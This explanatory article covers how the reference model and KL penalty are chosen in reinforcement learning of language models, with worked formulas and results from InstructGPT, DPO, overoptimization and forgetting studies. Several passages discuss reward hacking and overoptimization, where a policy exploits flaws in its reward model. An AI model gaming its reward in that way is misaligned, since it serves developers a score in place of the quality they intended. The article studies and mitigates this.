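# Choosing and updating the reference model in KL-regularized reinforcement learning of language models

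## The KL penalty, the reference model and how drift is measured

Reinforcement learning usually follows two earlier stages of language-model training. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning on example responses then produces a supervised model, often called the SFT model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to prompts, a scoring function grades them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score may come from a reward model, a network that predicts which responses people prefer, or from a mechanical check such as comparing a mathematical answer with the known one.

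Reinforcement learning can move a language model far from where it started, sometimes until it produces repetitive or nonsensical text that still scores well. The common safeguard is to penalize the model's distance from a frozen copy, called the reference model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes this penalty as the most popular form of regularization in training on human preferences, but notes that many recipes for reasoning models now omit it. The reference is most often the supervised model from which training started, though the mathematics doesn't require this.

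### The training loop

The model under training is the policy, written π. It assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. In a training step, the policy samples a response to a prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the scoring function returns a number r, the reward. The reference model then computes the probability it would have given each token in that response. It generates nothing, so it needs only forward passes, but *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a full pass over every sampled response still takes a lot of compute at scale.

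The policy's parameters θ then move by a policy-gradient update:

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(y | x)

The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes this response more likely, and Ψ measures how good the response was. A positive Ψ raises the response's probability and a negative one lowers it. REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, sets Ψ to the reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) can take several gradient steps on one batch of responses, and it keeps these steps small by clipping the ratio between a response's new and old probability to a narrow band around 1. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps the clipping but replaces PPO's separate value network with a comparison between each response and others that the policy sampled for the same prompt.

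### The objective and its optimum

With the penalty included, training maximizes this quantity, averaged over prompts:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward of the policy's responses. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference model π_ref, multiplied by a strength β that the developer chooses. The divergence is itself an average over the policy's own responses:

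KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

The KL divergence is zero when the policy and the reference model assign identical probabilities, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that are unlikely under the reference model. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula above multiplies each response's probability under the reference by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Lambert derives the formula by dividing the objective by −β, so that the problem becomes minimizing the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. That average equals the KL divergence between π and the distribution given by the formula, minus log Z(x), which does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is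 zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is the one the formula gives.

Lowering β lets the optimal policy move further from the reference. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 under the reference, and the less likely one earns a reward of 1 while the other earns 0. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives the rewarded response a probability of 0.45, and its KL divergence from the reference is 0.41 nats. At β = 0.1, the probability rises to 0.9996 and the divergence to 2.3 nats.

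The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference by a factor that depends on its reward. A response with zero probability under the reference therefore stays at zero whatever its reward, and a very rare one needs a large reward or a small β to become common. Because the reward and β enter the formula only as the ratio r/β, multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so values of β from studies with different reward scales are not comparable.

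### Two jobs for one model

A reference fixed at the starting model limits both the size of each update, since a sudden jump raises the penalty, and the policy's total distance from the start. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) describes the penalty as originally a trust region, a zone around the current policy within which an update is safe to take. Preference training later used the penalty to guard against reward hacking, where a policy exploits errors in the reward, and reasoning work uses it to preserve the base model's abilities. These two later purposes concern total distance, whereas the trust region concerns step size.

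The two jobs call for different values of β. In the toy case, a policy needs a β of about 0.15 to earn 99 percent of the available reward if the reference never moves. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally, in a worst-case analysis, that with a fixed reference β has to shrink roughly in proportion to the acceptable shortfall in reward. A penalty that weak does little to control the path the policy takes. If the developer periodically replaces the reference with the current policy, β can stay large, because each penalty restricts only the movement since the last replacement. The paper's full convergence guarantees cover a simplified class of policies, in which training adjusts weights on top of frozen features, so they do not establish what happens when a complete network is trained.

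PPO's clipping also limits step size, but it compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch, not with the reference model. Its effect depends on the number of gradient steps per batch. Lambert observes that developers often run PPO and GRPO with only one. The policy has then not yet moved away from the version that wrote the responses, so clipping never takes effect and the KL penalty is the main restraint left. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, takes 16 steps per batch, while the Tülu 3 models took four at 8 and 70 billion parameters and one at 405 billion. Huang and colleagues treat clipping as a complement to the penalty, since clipping alone does not define how far the policy should go.

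If the reference model is updated to follow the policy, the KL penalty still limits the size of each step but does little or nothing to limit the policy's total distance from its starting point. That distance then depends on things outside the penalty, such as the number of updates, the learning rate and when the developer stops training.

### Penalty and drift are different numbers

The penalty in the objective uses the KL divergence of the policy from the *current* reference, while drift is the KL divergence of the policy from the model that training started from. The two are equal if the reference stays fixed at the starting model, and most training software logs this value as "KL". They can be very different if the reference changes during training.

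In the toy case with β = 0.5, if the optimal policy becomes the new reference at the end of each round, the rewarded response has a probability of 0.9996 after five rounds. The penalty in the last round measures only that round's change of about 0.002 nats, while the drift from the starting model is 2.3 nats. A fixed reference with β = 0.1 gives exactly the same final policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives this equivalence for any number of resets when each round reaches its optimum. A low KL curve from a run with a moving reference is therefore no evidence that the policy stayed close to the starting model, and drift has to be measured against that model directly.

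### The reward–KL frontier

Methods should not be compared by reward alone, because nearly any method can gain reward if it is allowed to move far enough from the original model. Researchers therefore usually plot expected reward against KL divergence from that model. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) call these plots reward–KL tradeoff curves in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*. Varying a method's strength setting produces its curve, and a method is better where its curve is higher at the same KL. The upper edge of all such curves is the reward–KL frontier.

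Comparing two methods after an equal number of training steps can be misleading, because a strong KL penalty or a low learning rate slows the policy's drift from the reference model. At step 1,000, one run may have drifted three times as far as the other and earned a higher reward only for that reason. Lambert notes that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given distance from the reference model but may need more steps to reach that distance. In overoptimization, the proxy reward, the imperfect score that training maximizes, keeps rising while the gold reward, a better measure of quality, falls. Step counts are still useful for comparing how much training each method needs.

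A moving reference cannot beat a fully optimized fixed one on the training reward at equal drift from the starting model. Yang and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest expected reward at a given distance from the starting model is the starting model tilted exponentially by reward, the same form as π* above. They also show that any policy within that distance whose expected reward falls short of the optimum by at most ε must lie within ε/β of the optimum in KL, in the notation used here. If an experiment finds that a moving reference does better, the gain must come from training that stopped short of the optimum, as all real training does, or the comparison must use another measure, such as gold reward.

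Practitioners estimate the KL divergence on the horizontal axis from sampled responses, because computing it exactly would mean summing over infinitely many strings. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that the simple estimate, the average log-ratio over the samples, is correct on average but noisy, and can even be negative. Their alternative uses the same sampled text but replaces each token's log-ratio with the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at that point. Its variance is never higher than that of the simple estimate. When they used the matching gradient estimate to fine-tune GPT-2 towards positive film reviews, the resulting models were on the frontier more often. Small differences in KL between two methods are hard to trust unless the estimator and the number of samples are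 known.

Drift would not reliably measure lost ability even if it were estimated perfectly. Developers normally compute it on training prompts, so drift measured while training on algebra may not show a decline in translation. It also weights changes by probability, not importance. If a policy begins every response with a stock phrase that the starting model used one time in a hundred, and otherwise writes as before, drift is 4.6 nats even though no ability has been lost. If the policy instead abandons a solution method that the starting model used one time in a hundred, and spreads the freed probability evenly over everything else, drift is only 0.01 nats. The second figure is so much smaller because drift is averaged over the policy's own responses, which no longer include the abandoned method.

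### Sequence-level and token-level KL

The log-ratio of a whole response is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Sequence-level KL subtracts this sum from the reward, so the update penalizes each token for its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens, while token-level KL penalizes each token only for its own. Zhang and Ba argue that the token-level form suits reasoning, where responses are long and rewards reliable, even though the sequence-level form gives the true gradient of the objective above. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes implementations that spread the penalty across tokens and add the reward score at the end. Despite the per-token penalty, these are still sequence-level in Zhang and Ba's sense if the algorithm credits each token with the undiscounted sum of everything that follows.

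### Weight averages and their memory

Several alternatives to a fixed reference use weight averaging, which combines models by averaging their parameters rather than their outputs. The average of two networks is a single network of the same size, so it takes no more compute to run than either. The averaged network is not guaranteed to perform well in general. Zhang and Ba attribute part of the success of weight averaging to the fact that networks sharing an initialization often stay connected by a path of good models through parameter space.

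An exponential moving average (EMA) applies the idea along a single training run. It starts as a copy of the policy, and at each update it takes in a share μ of the policy's current parameters:

θ_ema ← (1 − μ) · θ_ema + μ · θ

Zhang and Ba's coefficient is the share of the old average retained, which is 1 − μ in the notation used here. With μ = 0 the average stays fixed, and with μ = 1 each update replaces it with the current policy. For values in between, each update multiplies a past policy's weight in the average by 1 − μ, so that weight has a half-life of ln 0.5 / ln(1 − μ) updates. The half-life is about 69 updates for μ = 0.01 and about 0.76 for μ = 0.6, where the latest policy makes up 60% of the average after each update. If the average is updated only once every hundred training steps, the half-life in training steps is a hundred times the number of updates.

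A reference model built from such an average trails the policy. If the policy moves at a steady rate, the gap settles at the distance the policy covers in 1/μ updates, which is 100 updates at μ = 0.01 and fewer than two at μ = 0.6. For small gaps, the KL divergence grows with the square of the gap, so the penalty depends on how fast the policy is currently moving and hardly at all on how far it has moved from its starting parameters. After 1,000 updates at μ = 0.01, those starting parameters have a direct weight of about 0.004 percent in the average.

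## Which fixed model to use as the reference

For a reference model that stays fixed throughout a training run, *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) names the base model as the usual alternative to the supervised model. A model from an earlier round of reinforcement learning or a stronger model from another developer would also fit the objective. The reference only has to assign probabilities to the policy's responses, which rules out models available solely through a chat interface.

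### What a reference makes cheap or costly

If a policy always gives the same response y to a prompt x, its KL divergence from the reference on that prompt is −log π_ref(y | x). This is 0.7 nats if the reference gives y a probability of one half, and 13.8 nats if the probability is one in a million.

The optimum formula also shows what a change of reference does. For two candidate references π_A and π_B:

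π_B · exp(r/β) = π_A · exp((r + b)/β), where b = β · log(π_B/π_A)

Switching the reference from A to B therefore gives the same optimal policy as keeping A and adding a bonus b to the reward. The bonus is positive for responses that are more likely under B than under A, and negative for those that are less likely.

The size of the bonus depends heavily on response length. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, used a default β of 0.02 and a reward whose differences represent the log-odds that a person prefers one response to another. With these settings, a response that is a thousand times more likely under B gains a bonus of 0.14, which moves an even preference to about 53 percent. But log-ratios add up over tokens, so if B favors a 200-token response by half a nat per token, the bonus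 is 2, which moves an even preference to about 88 percent.

When the reference is a base model, the KL penalty is small for ordinary continuations of text, whether or not they answer the user. When Ouyang and colleagues asked the largest GPT-3 model what a list in a piece of code was for, it wrote four options, as in a multiple-choice quiz. Their fine-tuned model explained the list. With GPT-3 as the reference, the quiz gets a small penalty, and the explanation gets a larger one. The penalty is also small for the many styles, languages and solution methods that pretraining text contains.

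If the reference is instead a supervised fine-tuned model, answering directly in the expected format incurs almost no KL penalty, so the policy can use its drift from the reference to improve its answers. But the KL term now penalizes anything that fine-tuning made rare, including useful behavior that the example responses happened to leave out.

An earlier RL checkpoint carries its old reward along. Suppose it is the optimal policy for a reward r₁ at strength β₁, starting from a model π₀. Training against it with a new reward r₂ at strength β₂ then has the optimum

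π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r₁/β₁ + r₂/β₂)

If the reference is the model from an earlier round of RL, the old reward keeps its full weight. This is useful when the earlier round trained the model to be polite and the new one trains it to do algebra. But if the earlier reward had a flaw, such as favoring long answers, the new model can keep giving long answers with little KL penalty.

If the reference is a stronger outside model, the KL penalty is positive from the first step because the policy starts out different from the reference. As the penalty's weight β grows, the optimal policy approaches the reference, and training turns into distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. An outside model may also split text into different tokens. It can still assign a probability to a whole response, but its token probabilities no longer match the policy's one-to-one, as a token-by-token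 penalty requires.

### The InstructGPT experiments

Ouyang and colleagues had to choose between the base and supervised models as the reference. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters on example responses, then trained them with PPO against a 6-billion-parameter reward model. People preferred the results, but the models scored lower than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in each prompt.

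| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised model | PPO | PPO with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning over paragraphs (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible ending (accuracy, %) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Ouyang and colleagues report in a single sentence that using GPT-3 as the reference, instead of the model where PPO started, gave similar results. GPT-3 seemed likely to preserve the tested abilities better, because supervised fine-tuning had already lowered the model's scores by several points on three of the four tests. A penalty towards a supervised model cannot restore what that model has lost.

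The two reference models may have been quite similar. PPO started from a supervised model trained for only two passes over the example responses, with 10 percent pretraining data mixed in, whereas the paper's supervised baselines were trained for 16 passes. The null result therefore applies to a lightly tuned reference, and might not hold for one that fine-tuning has moved far from the base model.

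The experiment on penalty strength is better documented. Ouyang and colleagues used the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with pretrained GPT as the reference, and raised β as far as 2.0, a hundred times the default. Even then, scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered to the base model's level, and the reward on held-out prompts dropped sharply.

Mixing in pretraining data worked much better. This variant pairs each PPO update with a second update that raises the probability of pretraining text, weighted by a coefficient γ. At γ of 20 or more, the small model recovered on both tests. A single value of 27.8 worked for all three model sizes. The reward fell somewhat as γ rose, but human ratings barely changed. The largest model still trailed GPT-3 on DROP and translation.

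Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the pretraining data distribution is what matters for keeping these abilities. The KL penalty applies only to responses the policy writes to training prompts, here mostly requests from OpenAI's customers, while the pretraining updates cover a much broader range of text. The two terms also differ in direction. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) calls the usual KL penalty mode-seeking, meaning that it lets the policy concentrate on a few responses the reference already favors. Raising the likelihood of existing text has the opposite effect, because it penalizes the policy for making any of that text improbable. The experiment changed the text and the direction together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

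The penalty still helped. With the pretraining mix in place, human ratings were best at a β of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) later also found that raising the penalty from 0.05 to 0.2 only partly prevented the loss of abilities, and that averaging model weights gave a much better tradeoff between reward and forgetting.

### Penalty strength and stronger references in DPO

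The most direct test of different fixed references comes from preference training without a reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) starts from the same KL-regularized objective but trains on stored pairs of better and worse responses, so its reference plays the same role in theory. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained two supervised models of about 7 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 response pairs scored by GPT-4. One model was built on Mistral 7B and the other, Tulu 2, on Llama 2. They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 804 prompts with GPT-4's own and a correction removes the advantage of longer answers.

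With each supervised model as its own reference, the scores were:

| β | Mistral | Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate text |

The best KL regularization strengths were a fifth to a tenth of the 0.1 that earlier projects had used with these models, and the collapse came soon after the best score. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model also did best at 0.02.

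Liu and colleagues studied why the reference both limits the policy's improvement and keeps it stable. Before training, the Mistral model gave the better response of a pair the higher probability only 43.5 percent of the time. Training raised this to 49.5 percent at β = 0.1 and 60.5 percent at β = 0.01. When the reference ranks responses badly, a strong penalty for moving away from it (a larger β) preserves much of the bad ranking. A weak penalty lets the probabilities of a few tokens change drastically, some by a factor of about 22,000 on average. The penalty applies to the sum over the whole response, so it doesn't prevent extreme changes to single tokens. Among common tokens, the one that marks the end of a response lost the most probability, and responses grew longer.

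They also removed the reference from the DPO objective. This is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a bonus for entropy, the spread of the policy's own probabilities. In the optimum formula, it corresponds to a reference that gives every string the same probability. The Mistral model then scored 12.84 at its best setting, against 16.25 with the supervised reference, and its responses averaged 745 tokens instead of 359. A reference that ignored the prompt and scored the response only as a piece of text reached 13.63. A reference that favors fluent text evidently helps, and one that also favors plausible answers to the prompt helps more. ORPO, which replaces the reference with another form of regularization, had scored 14.7 in a comparable setting. It had looked better than DPO only because the DPO model in that comparison used β = 0.1.

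Liu and colleagues swapped in two stronger reference models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (which scores 20.55 on the benchmark) and Llama-3-70B-Instruct (34.40). The table shows the best result over all values of β.

| Model in training | Itself as reference | Mistral-Instruct as reference | Llama 3 70B as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

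A stronger reference helped only when it came from the same family as the model in training. The much stronger Llama reference made the Mistral policy slightly worse, and Tulu 2 produced degenerate text with the Mistral reference at every β of 0.1 or below. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference must be similar to the policy in architecture or pretraining data, but they give no measure of similarity that a developer could check before training.

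The evidence for this condition is thin. It comes from four pairings, and with 804 prompts each score has a sampling error of roughly one point, so Tulu 2's gain of 0.7 from the Llama reference could be chance. The Mistral gain of 4 points is less likely to be chance, but much of it probably came from imitating the reference, Mistral-Instruct. The trained model ended just below that reference, and it still scored 18.74 at β = 10, where the penalty leaves the preference data little influence. The best β with a suitable outside reference was 1.0, fifty to a hundred times higher than with the supervised model. This is consistent with imitation, since there is less to gain from moving the policy away from a reference that already answers well.

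Liu and colleagues also used their best DPO version of the Mistral model, trained at β = 0.01, as the reference and trained the original supervised model again on the same data. The best result was 16.75 at β = 1.0, compared with 16.24 for the reference. The formula for stacked rewards predicts a similarly small change, because the two stages are equivalent to a single run at β = 0.0099 (1/0.01 + 1/1.0 ≈ 1/0.0099). With β = 0.01 in the second stage, the equivalent β is 0.005. That model scored 15.07, whereas the single run at 0.005 scored 12.36. Two stages with a stronger penalty may therefore train more safely than one stage with a weak penalty, even when both have the same theoretical optimum, though one pair of runs is weak evidence.

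### Whether the penalty prevents overoptimization

AlpacaEval scores and human ratings evaluate the policy at the end of a run. To see how the penalty affects the policy during training, researchers need a gold reward they can compute at every step. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward in place of human judgment and had it label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized GPT-3-type policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

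The gold reward first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of drift, their fit for reinforcement learning is

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

Here a and b are constants for a given proxy, and b shrinks as the proxy model gets larger. The formula's gold reward peaks where its derivative is zero, at log d = a/b − 1. It falls back to zero, the starting model's gold reward, at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the drift. Gao and colleagues warn that the fit probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

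Most of these runs had no KL penalty. In one experiment, Gao and colleagues varied its strength, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each and the starting model as the reference. A stronger penalty made a run settle at a smaller drift but did not change the gold reward at any given drift. They compare this effect to early stopping. The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given drift, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. This rise agrees with the theory that a penalized optimum gets the most training reward for its distance from the reference.

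If this holds generally, choosing β for a reference fixed at the starting model amounts to choosing when to stop training. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may be particularly sensitive to training settings, and they mostly used PPO's defaults. They also noticed that PPO's own limit on each update slowed the drift from the starting model and seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did, though they could not explain why. This matters for moving references, which also limit the size of each step more than the total distance from the starting model.

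Later evidence is mixed. Gao and colleagues' measurements contradict Lambert's claim that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and related methods, with half the error of a quadratic fit, when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold reward. This supports the finding that quality rises and then falls as the model drifts from the reference, but it does not test whether penalty strength shifts the curve.

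*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared KL penalties of several strengths with a method that keeps the policy near responses on which the reward model's predictions are valid. Under the KL penalty, the gold reward rose consistently only close to the starting model, while the other method avoided overoptimization at larger KL distances. The gold reward therefore depends on the form of the constraint as well as the KL distance. The region around the starting model is a poor match for the region where the reward model can be trusted, because it includes some responses that the reward model misjudges and excludes others that it judges well. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues similarly that optimizing a wrong reward inside a smaller region is still optimizing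 a wrong reward, and favors correcting the reward itself.

Changing the reference model also changes how the penalty restrains the policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found that resetting the reference worked better than using a weaker penalty towards the starting model or reducing that penalty in stages during the run. Gao and colleagues' early-stopping result therefore applies when the starting model is the reference, which is the only case they tested.

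Their work also shows that equal KL divergence does not imply equal optimization against the reward model when the methods differ, which limits what a reward–KL plot can show. They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, so even 60,000 samples per prompt give only 10 nats. Reinforcement learning used far more KL for a similar amount of optimization.

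### Training that starts from the base model

Some developers skip supervised fine-tuning and begin reinforcement learning from the base model, mostly for reasoning tasks with checkable answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that the reference is usually a frozen copy of the starting model. In these runs that is the base model, so developers don't have to choose between a base and a supervised reference.

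When the base model is the reference, the KL penalty also applies to behavior that supervised fine-tuning would already have taught. Suppose the scoring program accepts only answers in a certain format, and the base model uses that format once in a thousand responses. A policy that always uses it has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the base model, so at β = 0.1 the penalty takes 0.69 from a maximum reward of 1. If the run starts from a supervised model fluent in the format and uses that model as its reference, the penalty for the same behavior is almost zero. A value of β that works after supervised fine-tuning can therefore be too high for a run from the base model.

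Drift figures from the two kinds of run aren't comparable either. Drift in a run from the base model includes learning to answer questions, which a supervised model has already done before its run begins. The second policy can have a much lower drift figure and still be just as far from the base model.

Developers can respond by lowering β or dropping the penalty, as several large reasoning projects did in 2025. They can also let the policy learn the format first and then make that version the reference, though the reference is then no longer fixed.

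## Whether staying near the starting model preserves abilities

Drift from the starting model can do three kinds of damage. The model can forget skills. Its outputs can lose variety, so that it always gives one correct answer where it used to give several. Its behavior can also change on prompts unrelated to the training task, for instance in format or tone, even if its skills are intact. Only a reference fixed at the starting model penalizes this drift directly, so the choice between a fixed and a moving reference depends on how closely each kind of damage tracks the amount of drift.

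### Forgotten skills

The main evidence that forgetting increases with drift from the starting model comes from *RL's Razor* by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025). They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that used a binary success reward and no KL penalty. They measured forgetting as the drop in score on unrelated tests, such as general knowledge and programming for the language models and opening drawers for the robot.

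Settings such as the learning rate affect both learning and forgetting, so Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models and compared the best tradeoffs each method could reach. As the new skill improved, scores on the unrelated tests stayed nearly flat under reinforcement learning but fell under supervised fine-tuning, most sharply for mathematics.

To find out what predicts forgetting, they used a network small enough to train hundreds of times. They first trained it to label handwritten digits as even or odd and to recognize items of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any digit of the right parity counted as a correct answer, so many policies were equally good. A quadratic curve in KL(π₀ ‖ π), where π₀ is the starting model and π is the policy, explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. Drift, which averages over the policy's responses instead of the starting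 model's, explained 93 percent. Changes in the network's weights explained 34 to 58 percent, depending on the measure, and changes in its internal activations explained at most 55 percent. In the language models, the fit with KL(π₀ ‖ π) explained 71 percent.

Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct labels would keep the small network closest to its starting point, and used them for supervised training. The network forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning, which suggests that the relationship between staying near the starting point and forgetting less is not just a side effect of the training method.

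In other experiments, the link was looser. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), the correlation between KL(π₀ ‖ π) and forgetting across models, methods and datasets was 0.52, so a straight-line fit explains only about 27 percent of the variation. When two versions of supervised fine-tuning were compared, the one with the larger KL did not always forget more. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning that kept more of its earlier ability than a supervised one despite a larger KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning model had changed its outputs but preserved much of the internal computation behind the earlier task. Drift is therefore a useful warning sign of forgetting, but two models with equal drift can have lost very different amounts of ability.

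### Staying close without a penalty

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the low drift of reinforcement learning to on-policy training, in which the model learns from responses it has just written. They compared four methods on the chemistry task. Two of them, GRPO and a simplified REINFORCE, trained on the model's own output, and the simplified REINFORCE learned only from correct responses. Both reached a given accuracy with much less drift than the two methods that trained on outside text. Negative feedback does not explain the difference, because one of the methods that trained on outside text also learned from incorrect examples.

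When a response is either right or wrong, the always-correct policy with the least drift is the starting model restricted to its correct responses, with their relative probabilities unchanged. Its drift on a prompt is −log p, where p is the starting model's chance of answering correctly. This is 1.2 nats if p is 30 percent and 4.6 nats if p is 1 percent. The policy that maximizes the KL-regularized objective approaches this same policy as β goes to zero. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training without a penalty converges to the closest always-correct policy that the model can represent. The proof assumes a simpler class of policies than neural networks, and updates that fit their target exactly or with errors that shrink to zero.

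A developer may therefore not need a reference model to prevent most forgetting in short runs with a right-or-wrong reward. But the language models in these experiments made only one pass through their training prompts, so the results don't show that drift stays low in long runs. On-policy training also isn't enough by itself, since InstructGPT's PPO models learned from their own responses, with a KL penalty, and still scored well below GPT-3 on several benchmarks. The learned reward is a likely reason, because a reward model may always give a higher score to some response further from the starting model. A right-or-wrong reward stops changing the policy once every response is correct.

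In the small network, updates that caused a larger KL shift also tended to point more in the direction that increased errors on clothing images. A moving reference that limits the size of each step might therefore reduce forgetting, though many small steps can still add up to a large loss of ability.

### Variety in a path-finding model

If training ended at the always-correct policy closest to the starting model, the model would keep every correct answer it started with, in the original proportions. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* why this often doesn't happen and how a KL penalty affects it. They treat planning as finding a path through a network of nodes connected by one-way links. The model receives a start node and a target node, then writes a path one node at a time.

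The main experiment used a 100-node graph and a single-layer transformer. The starting model had learned from random walks, ten for each training pair of start and target nodes. It was then trained with policy gradient, with a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise. The theory assumes that the model's choice of next node depends only on the current node and the target. This was approximately true of the trained models.

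With a KL penalty towards the starting model, training can settle only where each possible next node k either has probability zero or satisfies

q(k) ∝ q₀(k) · exp(p(k)/β)

Here q₀(k) is the starting model's probability of choosing k, and p(k) is the chance that this choice leads to a valid path under the current policy. This is the optimum formula for whole responses applied to a single step, with p(k) in place of the reward. Two valid nodes with equal chances of success keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the starting model. The exception for zero matters because the policy never samples a node with zero probability, so neither the reward nor the penalty can raise that probability.

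The penalty reduces accuracy. Suppose the starting model gives the valid next nodes a combined probability of 0.9, and all later steps succeed. At β = 0.5, the formula raises this probability to 0.985. Over ten such steps, at most 86 percent of paths are valid.

The same penalty limits improvement much more when the starting model is weak. If the valid nodes start with a combined probability of 0.01, the penalty holds them to 0.07. The developer then needs a weaker penalty (β = 0.1 would allow 0.996) or a better reference. When the starting model is poor, it is therefore better to move away from it, because the penalty mostly preserves its mistakes. Wang and colleagues suggest that this explains why some studies found KL penalties helpful and others found them harmful.

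Without a KL penalty, the model's paths keep getting less varied even after every path it samples in training is correct. Each update then makes the path just sampled more likely. These changes cancel out on average, but some paths become more likely by chance, and nothing restores the probability of the others. Wang and colleagues prove that the policy's expected distance from a uniform distribution over the valid nodes never decreases.

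This argument only partly applies to GRPO, which compares responses within a group and makes no reward-driven update when all of them are correct. The policy can still lose variety earlier in training. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) model GRPO without a KL penalty in *Rate or Fate?* and find that the correct solution with the highest initial probability eventually dominates. The policy samples that solution most often, so training reinforces it most.

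The experiments by Wang and colleagues matched their theory. Without a penalty, training accuracy reached 100 percent, but the model eventually produced only one distinct path per pair in 100 attempts. Accuracy on new pairs declined as the paths became less varied. With a penalty, the model kept producing many different paths, but training accuracy stayed below 100 percent and gains on new pairs were limited. Stronger penalties increased variety and lowered training accuracy.

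### Training with and without a KL penalty

Larger models show the same loss of variety, which is usually seen in pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. A model can improve at k = 1 and get worse at k = 16 if it has stopped using approaches that solved some of the harder problems.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries. The table shows the model's scores on the training task's test set (Bird), a second set of database questions (Spider), and six mathematics benchmarks, where k ranged from 8 to 64. The forward KL penalty, KL(π₀ ‖ π), averages over responses that the starting model generated before training.

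| Training | Bird, single answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.35 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.37 |
| Standard KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.45 |
| Forward KL penalty | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 60.98 |

On the training task, the standard penalty recovered about half of the loss in pass@16. It gave no benefit on Spider, and on five of the six mathematics benchmarks the model did worse with it than without a penalty. The penalty applied only to database prompts, but that doesn't explain why the model did worse than with no penalty. Li and colleagues blame the standard penalty's tendency to concentrate the policy on a few likely responses.

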